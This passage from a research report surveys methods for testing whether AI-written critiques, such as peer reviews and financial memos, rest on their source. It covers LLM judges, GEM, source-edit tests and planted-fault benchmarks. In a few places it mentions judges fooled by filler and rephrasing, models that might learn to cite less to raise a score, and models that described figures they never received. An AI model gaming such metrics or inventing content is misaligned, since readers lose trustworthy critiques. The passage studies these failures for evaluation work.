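| Have GPT-4o rephrase the review | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Have Llama 3.1 rephrase it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
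| Add fixed, meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The judge was the most sensitive to missing sentences, but its score rose by a small but significant amount when the researchers added the same empty sentences to every review. More seriously, it gave higher scores to reviews written from the abstract alone than to those by people who had access to the whole paper. GEM-S penalized these abstract-only reviews about three times as heavily as GEM did, as it should, because it removes the abstract's contribution from the score.

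The methods differed less in how well they agreed with human grades. An instructor graded students' written reviews of each other's project proposals, and those grades correlated at 0.54 with the GPT-4o judge, 0.48 with GEM-S and 0.43 with GEM. Someone relying on this comparison alone would have favored the judge.

The researchers also built GRE-bench, which uses GEM and GEM-S to score reviews by language models against human reviews from ICLR. Several large models scored above the average human reviewer on GEM, and also on GEM-S with the abstract as the synopsis. When the synopsis also included a summary of the strengths and weaknesses stated by the papers' authors, human reviewers scored highest. The researchers attribute this to models readily repeating limitations the authors have already admitted, which people tend to leave out. If so, the models' lead came from text that was based on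 the source but told the authors nothing new, much like Memo B's figures for a lender who already has the accounts.

### What GEM assumes

The theory behind GEM relies on the data-processing inequality. Rewriting a critique without going back to the source or the reference can't increase the information it shares with the reference, so padding and rephrasing shouldn't raise the true mutual information. This requires the two reviewers to work independently, so that their critiques resemble each other only because both are about the same source.

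GEM, however, uses a language model to estimate the true value, and the guarantee holds only as far as that model's probabilities are close to the real ones. The researchers call this a strong assumption, so the tests on altered reviews are better evidence for the metric than the theory is.

GEM also needs other people's reviews as references. Most company memos have none, so someone would have to pay a second analyst to write one. These references must contain human judgment. If GPT-4o had written all of them, GEM might give GPT-4o the highest score simply for resembling itself. This is already a practical concern, since a detection tool classified 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews that Baumann and colleagues analyzed as AI-generated.

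GEM also measures agreement rather than grounding, since it never compares a critique with the full source. If two reviewers misread the same table the same way, each review makes the other more predictable and both score higher. A correct objection that nobody else raised may add nothing to the score. Memo C gets the growth rate wrong but could outscore Memo A because it mentions receivables.

### Newer judges and a stricter comparison

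A follow-up paper, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), repeated this kind of test on newer judges and more kinds of text, including ICLR 2026 reviews. The judges compared each review with a reference review of the same paper.

In one of its tests, a shuffle test of the grader, the researchers replaced each review with a review of another paper and checked whether the score fell. On the ICLR 2026 data, the scores given by Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini fell significantly. GPT-4o-mini's did not, even though it had a reference review of the right paper for comparison. The newer judges can therefore at least tell when a review is about the wrong paper.

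The judges did less well on subtler changes. None of the four significantly marked down ICLR reviews that a model had written from the abstract alone. On the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini gave higher scores when reviews contained meaningless filler, but the other two judges did not. Across all the datasets, changes that added no information raised the judges' scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests.

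GEM did better overall, with score increases in 7 of the 30 tests, but five of these came from the six tests on ICLR 2026. Rephrasing now raised GEM's score by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suspect that their new rewriting prompt was stronger because it let the model reorganize a review, which may have made the review easier to match with the reference. GEM also did not significantly penalize abstract-only reviews on this dataset. So the earlier evidence that GEM resists manipulation doesn't fully apply to newer reviews and stronger rewrites.

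The follow-up also introduced a metric that tests every critique against a mismatched source. A language model splits the reference review into separate statements and decides whether the critique supports each one. It then does the same with a review of an unrelated paper. The score rises with support for the reference review and falls with support for the unrelated one.

In the company example, suppose a second analyst made four statements about our company, and another analyst made four about a different one. Memo A's advice might support one statement in each set, so its score in a simplified version would be 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. Memo D might support three statements about our company and none about the other, for a score of 3/4 − 0 = 0.75. Generic text gains nothing because it supports statements about the wrong source as often as statements about the right one.

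None of the 30 manipulations significantly raised this metric's score. It was also the only method in the ICLR 2026 tests that significantly penalized the abstract-only reviews. But it agreed less with human graders. On two sets of student peer reviews, its correlations with instructors' ratings were 0.20 and 0.47, while the four judges' correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.54 on one set and from 0.53 to 0.63 on the other. Some of this gap may reflect things graders value besides information, such as clarity, and some may be noise, since the metric relies on many separate decisions by a language model.

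### Changing one fact

Editing one fact in a source can show whether a critique depends on that fact, whereas swapping the whole source can show only that the critique belongs to a particular paper or company. In a source-edit test, the evaluator changes one fact, has the model write a new critique, and compares it with the original. MetaRubric applies the same idea in training, using paired prompts that differ in one detail about a patient.

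Suppose we change the company's year-end receivables from 9.0m to 5.5m and ask for new memos:

| | Original accounts | Edited accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Receivables at year end | 9.0m | 5.5m |
| Growth in receivables | 80% | 10% |
| Growth in revenue | 15% | 15% |
| Average time customers take to pay | 71 days | 44 days |

Customers took about 46 days to pay the year before, so they now pay slightly faster. The model that wrote Memo D should therefore drop its complaint about slow payment, while the model that wrote Memo A would presumably give the same advice.

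The edit also affects cash flow. If customers owe 3.5m less, the company should have collected about 3.5m more cash, which would raise operating cash flow from 1.5m to 5.0m. Cash flow would then have fallen by only 1.0m instead of 4.5m, so Memo D's objection to the word "cash-generative" should become milder but needn't disappear. If the tester left cash flow at 1.5m, a careful critic might instead point out that the accounts don't show where the cash went. The tester therefore has to decide in advance how a grounded critique should change.

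Checking for any change at all wouldn't be enough, because a new version of Memo B would report receivables of 5.5m and still contain no analysis. Models also tend to vary their wording each time they write, so the test needs a control that changes only the wording or layout of the source.

### Reviews of edited papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran a test with such a control on 133 papers from leading AI conferences. A language model mapped how each paper's results supported its conclusions and main findings, then broke one of the links. In one paper, it lowered a consistency score for ChatGPT from 0.907 to 0.807 so that the result no longer supported the conclusion. In another, it changed a claim to outperform certain earlier methods so that it covered "all existing models". The control edits switched between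 British and American spelling, changed active sentences to passive, added small language errors or moved tables. People checked a sample of the edits meant to break the reasoning and found that about 90% did make the paper less sound.

Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the original and edited papers. They included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek models and systems trained specifically for reviewing. The researchers measured how many comments concerned the soundness of the research, how positive the review was, and what score it gave. For each measure, let c be the average change after a faulty edit, n the average change after a control edit, and s the standard deviation of the changes after control edits. The reviewer's sensitivity is

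$$z = \frac{|c - n|}{s}$$

averaged over the three measures. The most sensitive reviewer scored 0.126, and none of the twelve responded significantly more to faulty edits than to harmless ones. To check that the test could detect a response, the researchers built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the fault and lowered its score. It scored 1.702.

Harmless edits changed the reviews a great deal. Only 27% to 57% of the distinct points across an original review and its control version appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. Without the control, these changes could have looked like sensitivity to the paper's content.

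The three measures describe whole reviews, so one new comment about a contradiction might have had little effect on them if the rest of the review stayed the same. The models are also old.

A test on current models gives a more mixed result. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 review 60 papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. Each paper came in five versions: the original, one with a single wrong number in the text, one with five wrong numbers, one with those five numbers deleted, and one without the experiments section or any tables. The wrong numbers contradicted the rest of the paper.

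When the paper contained five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them. Only about one in ten reviews of the original paper contained the same values by coincidence. Yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. This drop was smaller than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper for Haiku and Sonnet, and about a point larger than that difference for Opus.

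The text of the reviews therefore depended on the source much more than the scores did. But a review that quotes a wrong number counts even if the reviewer only repeated it in a summary of the results, without noticing that it was wrong. A better baseline would be how often reviews of the original paper quoted the correct versions of the same numbers.

Removing the evidence altogether had surprisingly little effect on scores. Without the experiments and tables, Opus's score fell by about 6 points and Sonnet's by about 2.5, while Haiku's didn't fall. The researchers had decided beforehand to trust their main comparison, between wrong and deleted numbers, only for reviewers whose scores fell by at least 10 points in this condition. None did, so that comparison was inconclusive. Still, a reviewer's scores are unreliable if they barely change when a research paper's evidence is removed.

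Comparisons between different papers give similar results. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Two models that read the text of the same papers gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. *PRISM* (2026) measured review quality, such as how many of a paper's flaws a review found. On these measures, reviews by five automated systems barely differed between accepted and rejected papers, while human reviews differed more. Part of the difference in human reviews arises because those reviews helped decide which papers were accepted.

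Neither source-edit study tracked the specific comment that relied on the edited fact. Dycke and Gurevych averaged over whole reviews, and Nguyen and Bagci looked for quoted values and changes in the overall score. For the company's accounts, an informative test would check whether the complaint about slow-paying customers disappears when receivables fall to 5.5m and stays when only the spelling changes.

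## Scoring comments one by one

Most of the tests so far give one result for a whole critique, so a few precise comments can hide many generic ones. Scoring each comment separately avoids this and shows the writer which comments to fix. Researchers have done this by tracing a comment's figures back to the source, by linking the comment to the claim it disputes, and by rating it on a scale.

### Dividing a critique into comments

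Scoring comments one by one requires deciding where each comment ends and the next begins. In *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive*, Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) extracted 207,000 comments from 60,000 peer reviews by splitting the text at line breaks, bullet points and numbering. They checked 100 of the comments by hand and found that 94 were correctly divided.

This works only if reviewers format their reviews as lists, and many don't. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 turn each review into a list of items. In a sample of 30 reviews, an automatic comparison matched 95% of the sentences in the lists to the original reviews, and 88% of the original sentences to the lists. Two people checked the results and found no invented or lost content. Most mismatches came from errors in splitting sentences or from headings left out by design.

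How a program divides a memo into comments affects the scores. Memo D's main comment is that receivables rose 80% while revenue rose 15%, so the growth did not generate cash. If a program splits this comment in two, it separates the criticism from the figures that support it. Either half could then lose marks for missing what the other half contains, although the whole comment deserves neither deduction.

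### Tracing figures to the source

The simplest measures look only at numbers. Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, describe a system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports on what it finds. To evaluate the reports, they use a measure called numeric groundedness, which relies on fixed rules instead of a language model:

1. The program divides the report into units. A unit is a sentence, a list item or a row of a table.
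2. It extracts every number and converts it to a standard form, so that $1.5M becomes 1500000. It does the same for the cited sources.
3. It looks for each of the report's numbers in the sources cited in the same unit, then in those cited elsewhere in the section, and then in those cited anywhere in the report. If this fails, it searches the report's earlier sections and the system's own research notes.
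4. It tags the number according to where it was found, and each tag has a score.
5. It averages the scores.

| Where the program finds the number | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same unit | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, when the unit has no citation | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, when the unit has no citation | 0.7 |
| Only in an earlier section or the research notes | 0.5 |
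| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, when the unit cites something else | 0.4 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, when the unit cites something else | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, and the program can't open the cited source | 0.1 |
| Nowhere, although it can open the cited source, or there is no citation | 0 |

If a report contains n numbers and number i has the score w_i, its numeric groundedness is

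$$NG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

Jia and colleagues average within each section first and then weight the sections by how many numbers they contain, which gives the same result.

We can apply these rules to the four memos, assuming that every sentence with a figure cites the accounts, that the program knows the accounts are in millions, and that there are no research notes. Memo C contains the two growth rates it compares, and Memo D contains six figures.

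| Memo | Figures found in the accounts | Figures not found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | Undefined (0/0) |
| B | 46.0m, 9.0m, 1.5m | None | 3/3 = 1.0 |
| C | 15% | 8% | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| D | 80%, 15%, 6.0m | 46 days, 71 days, 4.5m | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Memo B gets a perfect score for copying three figures. Memo D, the only one with any analysis, scores no higher than Memo C, which contains a misreading of the accounts. Memo D loses marks because its calculated figures don't appear in the accounts.

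One of Memo D's successes is also accidental. The memo says revenue rose by 6.0m, and the program finds 6.0m in the accounts only because last year's operating cash flow was the same amount. If the model had kept research notes containing the three missing figures, each would earn 0.5 and the memo would score 0.75, still less than Memo B.

Accidental matches can also hide errors. Suppose Memo C had used the wrong row and reported that receivables rose 15%. Its score would rise to 1.0, because 15% appears in the accounts as revenue growth. Jia and colleagues warn about this problem. In their example, a report cites a source for 15% revenue growth, but the source gives 15% as user growth.

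Jia and colleagues therefore use a second measure, called factuality, which checks a report's claims against the sources it cites, much as *DEER* does. They applied both measures to reports by three systems, with 35 reports per system on each of two document collections. One collection was of United Nations and World Health Organization (WHO) documents, and the other was of research papers on AI agents. Both measures run from 0 to 100 here.

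| System | UN and WHO: numbers | UN and WHO: factuality | AI papers: numbers | AI papers: factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 34.1 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 36.1 |
| o3-deep-research | 65.7 | 74.5 | 64.7 | 82.4 |
| Nomad | 60.2 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 45.5 |

On the AI papers, Nomad and o3-deep-research scored almost the same for numbers but 37 points apart for factuality. Finding a report's numbers in its sources is therefore weak evidence that the sources support its claims. Some of the gap may reflect missing citations rather than false claims, since a claim with no citation scores only 0.3 out of 1 for factuality.

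A claim whose citation doesn't support it earns 0, so a writer could raise the factuality score by deleting the bad citation. On the numeric measure, deleting a wrong citation also raises a number's score, from 0.4 to 0.8, if the right source appears elsewhere in the section. Scoring this way makes sense if a misleading citation is worse than none, but a model trained on these scores might learn to cite less.

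Numeric groundedness is still a useful test for invented figures. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and isn't affected by confident prose. But it doesn't cover comments without figures, such as "receivables nearly doubled", and it doesn't check whether a figure supports a criticism.

### Checking calculations

Memo D's calculated figures need a checker that can do the arithmetic. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes one for answers to questions about company filings. A language model splits each answer into claims and sorts them into six types: numerical values, dates and periods, facts about people or companies, comparisons, regulations and calculations. The system then finds relevant evidence and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

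For a calculation, the system identifies the formula from a library of 47, takes the inputs from the filing's tables, and recalculates the answer. It allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding.

Suppose the library includes the formula for how long customers take to pay. The system would calculate 9.0 / 46.0 × 365 = 71.4 days from the accounts. Memo D gives 71 days, which is about 0.6% lower and would narrowly fail. Its figure of 46 days for the previous year would also fail, because the exact figure is 45.6. Both figures are rounded to whole days, as is normal, so a checker for critiques would work better if its tolerance depended on the number of digits the writer gives.

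Guo and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 answers containing 4,847 claims labelled by three financial experts. It detected false or unsupported claims with an F1 score of 91.4, compared with 76.7 for FActScore, a general-purpose method that treats all claims alike. The difference was largest for calculations, where the scores were 90.2 and 58.4. Models also got calculations wrong most often, at 28.4%, compared with 19.7% for plain numerical values.

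The system found 90.2% of the bad claims overall, but only 71.4% on 50 claims with a false value within 5% of the true one. With so few claims, sampling error alone could put the real rate anywhere from about 59% to 84%, but a drop is plausible because a nearly correct number looks much like a correct one. Using stricter numerical thresholds, the system caught 89% of these small errors, but its false alarm rate rose by 8.3 percentage points.

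Near misses often don't matter in a critique. If Memo D had given receivables as 9.2m instead of 9.0m, its conclusion would be the same. But near misses do matter when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a loan agreement requires the company's customers to pay within 70 days on average. A memo that reported 69 days instead of 71 would be wrong by only about 3%, but it would hide a breach of the agreement.

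A checker designed for answers may also raise more false alarms on critiques. Hedged wording, such as "may" and "approximately", caused 52% of *FinGround*'s false alarms, and critics hedge often. *FinGround* could also label Memo D's dispute with management as contradicted, just as the attribution test would fail it.

Retrieval is another source of error. In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts used the system on 43 filings and reported 27 errors that it missed. About 15 of these involved calculations whose inputs were outside the passages the system retrieved. Giving the checker the whole source would avoid this problem for a short set of accounts, though perhaps not for a filing of several hundred pages.

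Like *DEER*'s claim verification, *FinGround* would also pass Memo B, because the accounts support every claim in it.

### Linking criticisms to claims

Another way to test a critical comment is to look for the statement in the source that it disputes. Ou and colleagues built *CLAIMCHECK*, a dataset of peer reviews, to find out how well people and models can do this.

They started with 1,575 public reviews of 378 papers that the NeurIPS conference had rejected in 2023 and 2024. They chose rejected papers because the public version is the one the reviewers read, whereas accepted papers are usually revised before publication. They kept only reviews that contained certain keywords and concerned language technology, the annotators' own field, which left 60 reviews of 41 papers.

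The annotators were doctoral students and full-time researchers, all of them among the paper's authors. They worked in three stages:

1. They highlighted passages in each review that disputed something the paper claimed. They skipped complaints about unclear writing or missing references.
2. They linked each passage to the claims it disputed, mostly choosing from a list that GPT-4o had extracted from the paper. A claim counted only if the criticism clearly disputed its truth or accuracy, without relying on any other claim.
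3. They labelled each linked criticism by type, by how subjective it was, and by how far they agreed with it.

The annotators found 168 weaknesses and could link 120 of them (71%) to at least one claim. The other 48 had passed the first stage, so an annotator had thought that each disputed something in the paper. A criticism can be specific to a paper even if annotators can't link it to an exact claim, because it may concern the argument as a whole or a claim that the paper implies but never states. A measure that counted only linked criticisms would exclude more than a quarter of those that people wrote after reading the paper.

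Experts also disagreed about the links. In a pilot on five reviews, the researchers compared the annotators' choices in pairs, with identical selections scoring 100. For the disputed claims, the average was 28.5 when only exact matches counted and 45.8 with partial credit for similar wording. For the highlighted weaknesses, it was 52.4 with partial credit.

The annotators agreed even less about whether a criticism was justified. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was below 0.2 both for whether the criticism was well founded and for how subjective it was. They agreed much more on whether a criticism concerned the paper's novelty (0.78). Five reviews is a very small sample, but the results suggest that a single expert's link is a poor answer key. Several experts would need to annotate each comment, which makes the method expensive.

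### How models did in 2025

Ou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1, which were leading models or close to it when the work began. All are now far behind the best systems, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the kinds of mistakes they made are more informative.

When linking reviewers' criticisms to claims, all four models agreed with the annotators less than the annotators agreed with each other. The models did better at labelling criticisms by type, probably because words such as "novel" and "convincing" often indicate the type.

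The models also had to make human criticisms more specific. Two people compared 20 of each model's rewrites with the originals without knowing which was which. For o3-mini, they preferred the rewrite 30% of the time and the original 7.5% of the time, but in another 17.5% of cases the rewrite had changed the meaning. For o1, they preferred the original 30% of the time and the rewrite 22.5% of the time. Ties were the most common verdict for every model.

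Some rewrites removed the details that made a comment easy to trace. One reviewer had quoted a sentence from the paper, given its line number and asked what evidence supported it. GPT-4o's version dropped the line number and quotation marks, then added a general suggestion to compare the method with others. The new version was longer and more polite, but the authors would have had more trouble finding the quoted sentence.

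In the hardest task, the model received the paper and one of its claims, and had to find a weakness in the claim. GPT-4o then compared the result with what the human reviewer had written about the same claim:

| Model | Different weakness | Similar | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| o3-mini | 80.5% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| o1 | 83.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% |

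A model that names a different weakness from the reviewer's may still be right, since a claim can have several faults and the reviewer may have mentioned only one. But when Ou and colleagues read the models' criticisms, they found many too generic. One named two quantities and said that the paper lacked precise evidence for a link between them. Some criticisms were wrong, such as those denying that the paper discussed the claim at all.

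The complaint about missing evidence refers to a particular claim, so it would pass a test that checked only for a link. But it leaves out both which evidence is missing and why the existing evidence fails. A writer could make the same complaint about almost any claim in any paper. In our example, the equivalent is "the accounts do not provide enough evidence that the growth was cash-generative." This disputes the right statement but omits the fall in cash flow, which is the reason to doubt it.

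### Rating where and what

RevUtil, a dataset by Sadallah and colleagues, rates review comments on four qualities, one of which is "Grounding & Specificity". To score well on it, a comment has to identify the part of the paper it is about and say what is wrong with that part or what it lacks. In this report's terms, both requirements describe specificity, since a comment can meet them even if the paper doesn't support its claim.

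The dataset contains 1,430 comments from the weakness and discussion sections of reviews for machine learning and language technology conferences. Three annotators rated every comment from 1 to 5 on each quality. Two held or were studying for doctorates in computing, and were chosen from 48 candidates for their performance in trial rounds. The third was the paper's main author.

The researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which large disagreements count more than small ones. Let O_ij be the share of comments that received i from one rater and j from the other, and let E_ij be the share expected by chance. Then

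$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

A disagreement of two points therefore counts four times as much as a disagreement of one point.

The annotators' average agreement on grounding and specificity was 0.435, the lowest of the four qualities. On actionability, meaning how easily the authors could act on a comment, it was 0.614. For 187 comments, the three annotators each gave a different score for grounding and specificity. Indirect references seem to have been the main reason. For example, a comment that a method "is only tested on two datasets" doesn't name a section, but the authors would probably know where to look. Only some annotators gave credit for that.

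Sadallah and colleagues also trained a small model to give the ratings. They first had GPT-4o label about 10,000 more comments, using examples that the researchers had scored by hand. They then used most of these labels to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that a university can run on its own computers. Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with the human annotators on grounding and specificity from 0.27 to 0.53, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o.

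The model agreed with the annotators (0.53) better than they agreed with each other (0.435). This can happen when each annotator has quirks and the model gives something closer to the typical score. The result means only that the model reproduces these annotators' ratings about as well as their disagreements allow, not that it judges comments better than an expert could.

The researchers used the model to compare human reviews of 20 papers with reviews by GPT-4, an older model. The human comments averaged 2.92 for grounding and specificity, compared with 2.43 for GPT-4's. When one of the researchers rated the comments by hand, the averages were 3.28 and 2.91, a difference that could be due to chance.

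### Rating a comment without its source

The RevUtil rater receives only the comment, so it can flag Memo A's advice as vague but can't distinguish Memo C's misreading from Memo D's correct figures. It would probably give top marks to Memo C's complaint about strict credit, because the complaint names a line in the accounts and describes a problem with it.

Sadallah and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 comments again with the full paper in its prompt. Its agreement with people fell for every quality except verifiability, which measures how well a comment justifies its claims. They suggest that the extra text distracted the model.

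That is a reasonable argument against including the paper if the aim is to reproduce the existing ratings. But the human annotators had also rated the comments in isolation. If GPT-4o had used the paper to catch a misreading and lowered its score, its agreement with them would have fallen. So the experiment can't show whether a rater with the paper would detect ungrounded comments better. Testing this would require people to rate comments with the paper at hand, including some comments with known misreadings.

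Reviewers now use the same criteria in practice. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for major computational linguistics conferences, describes its pilot of a tool called REVAS in *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026). Reviewers could paste their list of weaknesses into the tool, which flagged comments that did poorly on the four RevUtil qualities. In March 2026, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. After the reviewers revised their text, the average ratings went up.

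The same tool measured the improvement, so the pilot shows that reviewers can write comments that the tool rates more highly. The tool has no access to the submission, which protects confidentiality but prevents it from checking facts. A reviewer who misread a table could raise the rating of a false comment by adding the table's number. ACL Rolling Review says that a review the tool doesn't flag isn't necessarily good, and it plans to check whether authors complain less about reviews. That would be better evidence, because authors know what is in their paper.

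Kuznetsov and colleagues also used the RevUtil rater, alongside a much simpler measure that counts explicit references to the paper by searching for phrases such as "Sec. 1", "Fig. 1", "p.3" and "L105". Reviews contained two or three such references on average, and the count correlated fairly well with the RevUtil ratings. Counting takes almost no compute, so it suits large archives of old reviews. But the count is very easy to manipulate, since anyone can add "see Section 3" to a generic comment. The researchers warn that people could game all of their measures, and they advise against using them to identify poor reviews without further testing and human oversight.

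### Differences between scales

Other projects define specificity similarly but use the result differently. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, has a judge rate "grounding specificity" from 1 to 5, with the same two components as RevUtil: how explicitly the comment refers to a part of the paper, and how clearly it identifies the problem there.

Merging the components can make the middle of a scale hard to interpret. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) rates generated reviews on such a scale. Under its guidelines, scores of 2 and 3 both mean that authors can't confidently tell which part of the paper a comment addresses. An average of 3 could therefore come from comments that authors can't place, or from a mixture of very precise and very vague ones. Reporting how many comments received each score would distinguish the two cases.

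*RbtAct* (2026) avoids some of this by assessing specificity and groundedness separately. A benchmark that does the same could show that a comment like Memo C's is specific but not grounded, if the grader has the source.

*PRISM* uses a shorter scale. A language model divides a review into comments and rates each one 0, 1 or 2 on five qualities: actionability, specificity, justification, whether the comment proposes a solution, and tone. If D_k is the rating for quality k, the score for comment c is

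$$CLC(c) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{5} D_k(c)$$

The review's score is the average of its comments' scores. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and specificity contributes at most a fifth of the total.

A judge might give Memo A's advice to diversify the customer base 0 for specificity, 0 for justification, 1 for actionability, and 2 each for proposing a solution and for tone. The total is 5/10, or 0.5, for a sentence that someone could have written without opening the accounts. If Memo C ended its complaint by recommending that the company give customers longer to pay, the comment would name the line, give a reason, propose a clear step and be polite. It could score 1.0 unless the judge checked the 8% against the accounts. A benchmark meant to measure grounding would have to report specificity separately or require a minimum score for it.

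*ActReview* (2026), a method for training models to write reviews, handles false statements more directly. Its judge scores reviews from 0 to 5 on technical accuracy, depth, actionability and overall usefulness. The judge is instructed to favor exact locations over longer but vaguer suggestions, and to penalize comments that only tell authors to "add more details" or that invent content the paper under review doesn't have. A score of 0 is reserved for answers that are fundamentally wrong, hallucinated or off the task. The overall score is a separate judgment, not an average, so a review that invents a table can still get a low overall score even if it scores well on actionability. A judge can follow these instructions reliably only if it can consult the paper under review.

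| Scale | Range | How it treats specificity | How it treats false statements about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevUtil | 1–5 | One rating for where the problem is and what it is | Not part of the grounding rating |
| *CoCoReviewBench* | 1–5 | One rating for the same two components | Not part of the grounding rating |
| *PRISM* | 0–2 | One of five equally weighted ratings | Not part of the specificity rating |
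| *ActReview* | 0–5 | Favors an exact location, problem and remedy | Lowers the score |

Because the definitions and ranges differ, a 4 from one project can't be compared with a 4 from another. *ProReviewer* (2026) averages ratings from three graders, GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek-V4 flash and the RevUtil rater, for qualities that include grounding. This reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but it won't reveal a misreading that every grader misses.

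### Recognizing comments made generic

Paper authors can judge comments on their work better than an outside rater can, because they know what their paper contains. *GoodPoint* (April 2026), a study of feedback on research papers, includes authors' ratings of how specific the feedback was. Comments by Gemini-3-flash averaged 4.42 out of 5, and comments by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 2.89.

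The ratings show that readers notice large differences in specificity when asked about it directly, which fits the research on the Barnum effect. They don't show whether the more specific comments were right. Authors may well notice that a comment misreads a table, but they have no reason to mark it down for that when rating its specificity.

The study also tested whether an automated judge could recognize comments with deliberate defects. The judge recognized most kinds of defect more than 94% of the time, but it recognized comments that had been made generic only 62.5% of the time.

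Weak rewrites may partly explain this. It is easy to make a comment rude or make it contradict the paper, but harder to remove everything specific and still leave a sensible comment. Suppose someone tries to make Memo D's complaint generic by writing, "Customers are taking longer to pay, which could strain the company's cash." The figures are gone, but the comment would still be false for any company whose customers are paying faster, so a judge could reasonably not classify it as generic.

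The rewrites therefore need a test, and a small version of the shuffle test would work. People could compare each rewritten comment with several other papers on similar topics and keep only the comments that fit most of those papers. If the judge still missed three in eight, the problem would be in the judge rather than the rewrites. It would be a serious problem in training, because rewarding a model with this judge's scores would do less to reduce generic comments than almost any other defect.

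## Whether grounded critiques find real faults

A reviewer can quote the right table accurately and still miss the error that invalidates the paper. Peer review offers the best evidence on how often this happens, because researchers have planted errors in papers, asked scientists to rate individual comments, and compared reviews written by models with those written by people.

### Generic comments from older and newer models

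Early chatbots often wrote generic criticism that could apply to many papers. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) gave GPT-4 and eight other models 13 short papers, each containing an error. GPT-4 found seven of the errors, and the others found none. Some of the weaker models criticized a theoretical paper for having no experiments, although most theoretical papers have none.

The author ratings in *GoodPoint* suggest that leading models now write far more specific comments, and most of those comments seem to be right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct and 93.5% were well evidenced. Advice like Memo A's offers no evidence from its source, so few of these criticisms can have been of that kind.

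In the same study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviews of the same paper were more alike (0.882) than human ones (0.811). Careful readers of one paper should often notice the same flaw, so this overlap isn't in itself a sign of generic writing. Similarity between reviews of different papers, which Baumann and colleagues also found, is a better sign. But because AI reviewers overlap more, a second one adds less than a second person would.

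Reviewers can also agree on where a problem lies without agreeing on what it is. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticized, but only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* reports that some models also described figures they had not received.

### Finding planted faults

In a planted-fault test, the evaluator inserts an error into the source and checks whether the critique identifies it. For our company, the evaluator could change management's text to say that revenue grew 25%, leave the table at 15%, and check whether a memo points out the contradiction. Because the evaluator already knows the right answer, experts don't have to agree on whether a criticism is fair.

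Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, built a test of this kind called SPECS. A language model edits papers from AAAI-25, a large AI conference, to introduce five kinds of faults. A program accepts an edit only if it matches the original text and the paper still compiles. After a system has reviewed the edited paper, a judge decides whether the review explicitly identifies the fault.

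The researchers compared a single prompt with a system that works in stages. The system examines the paper separately for each kind of fault, running code to check the mathematics and searching the web for related work. It then drafts a review, checks the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revises it.

| Kind of fault | Faults planted | Found by a single prompt | Found by the full system |
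|---|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper frames its problem) | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The large gain shows that a model's detection rate depends heavily on how people use it. But SPECS gives credit only for the planted fault and does not penalize false criticisms, so a review that listed every conceivable problem could score well.

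In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, so they often missed different errors. Pooling their reviews would also pool their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the paper. A system could look for omissions with a generic checklist and still report only items missing from that particular paper.

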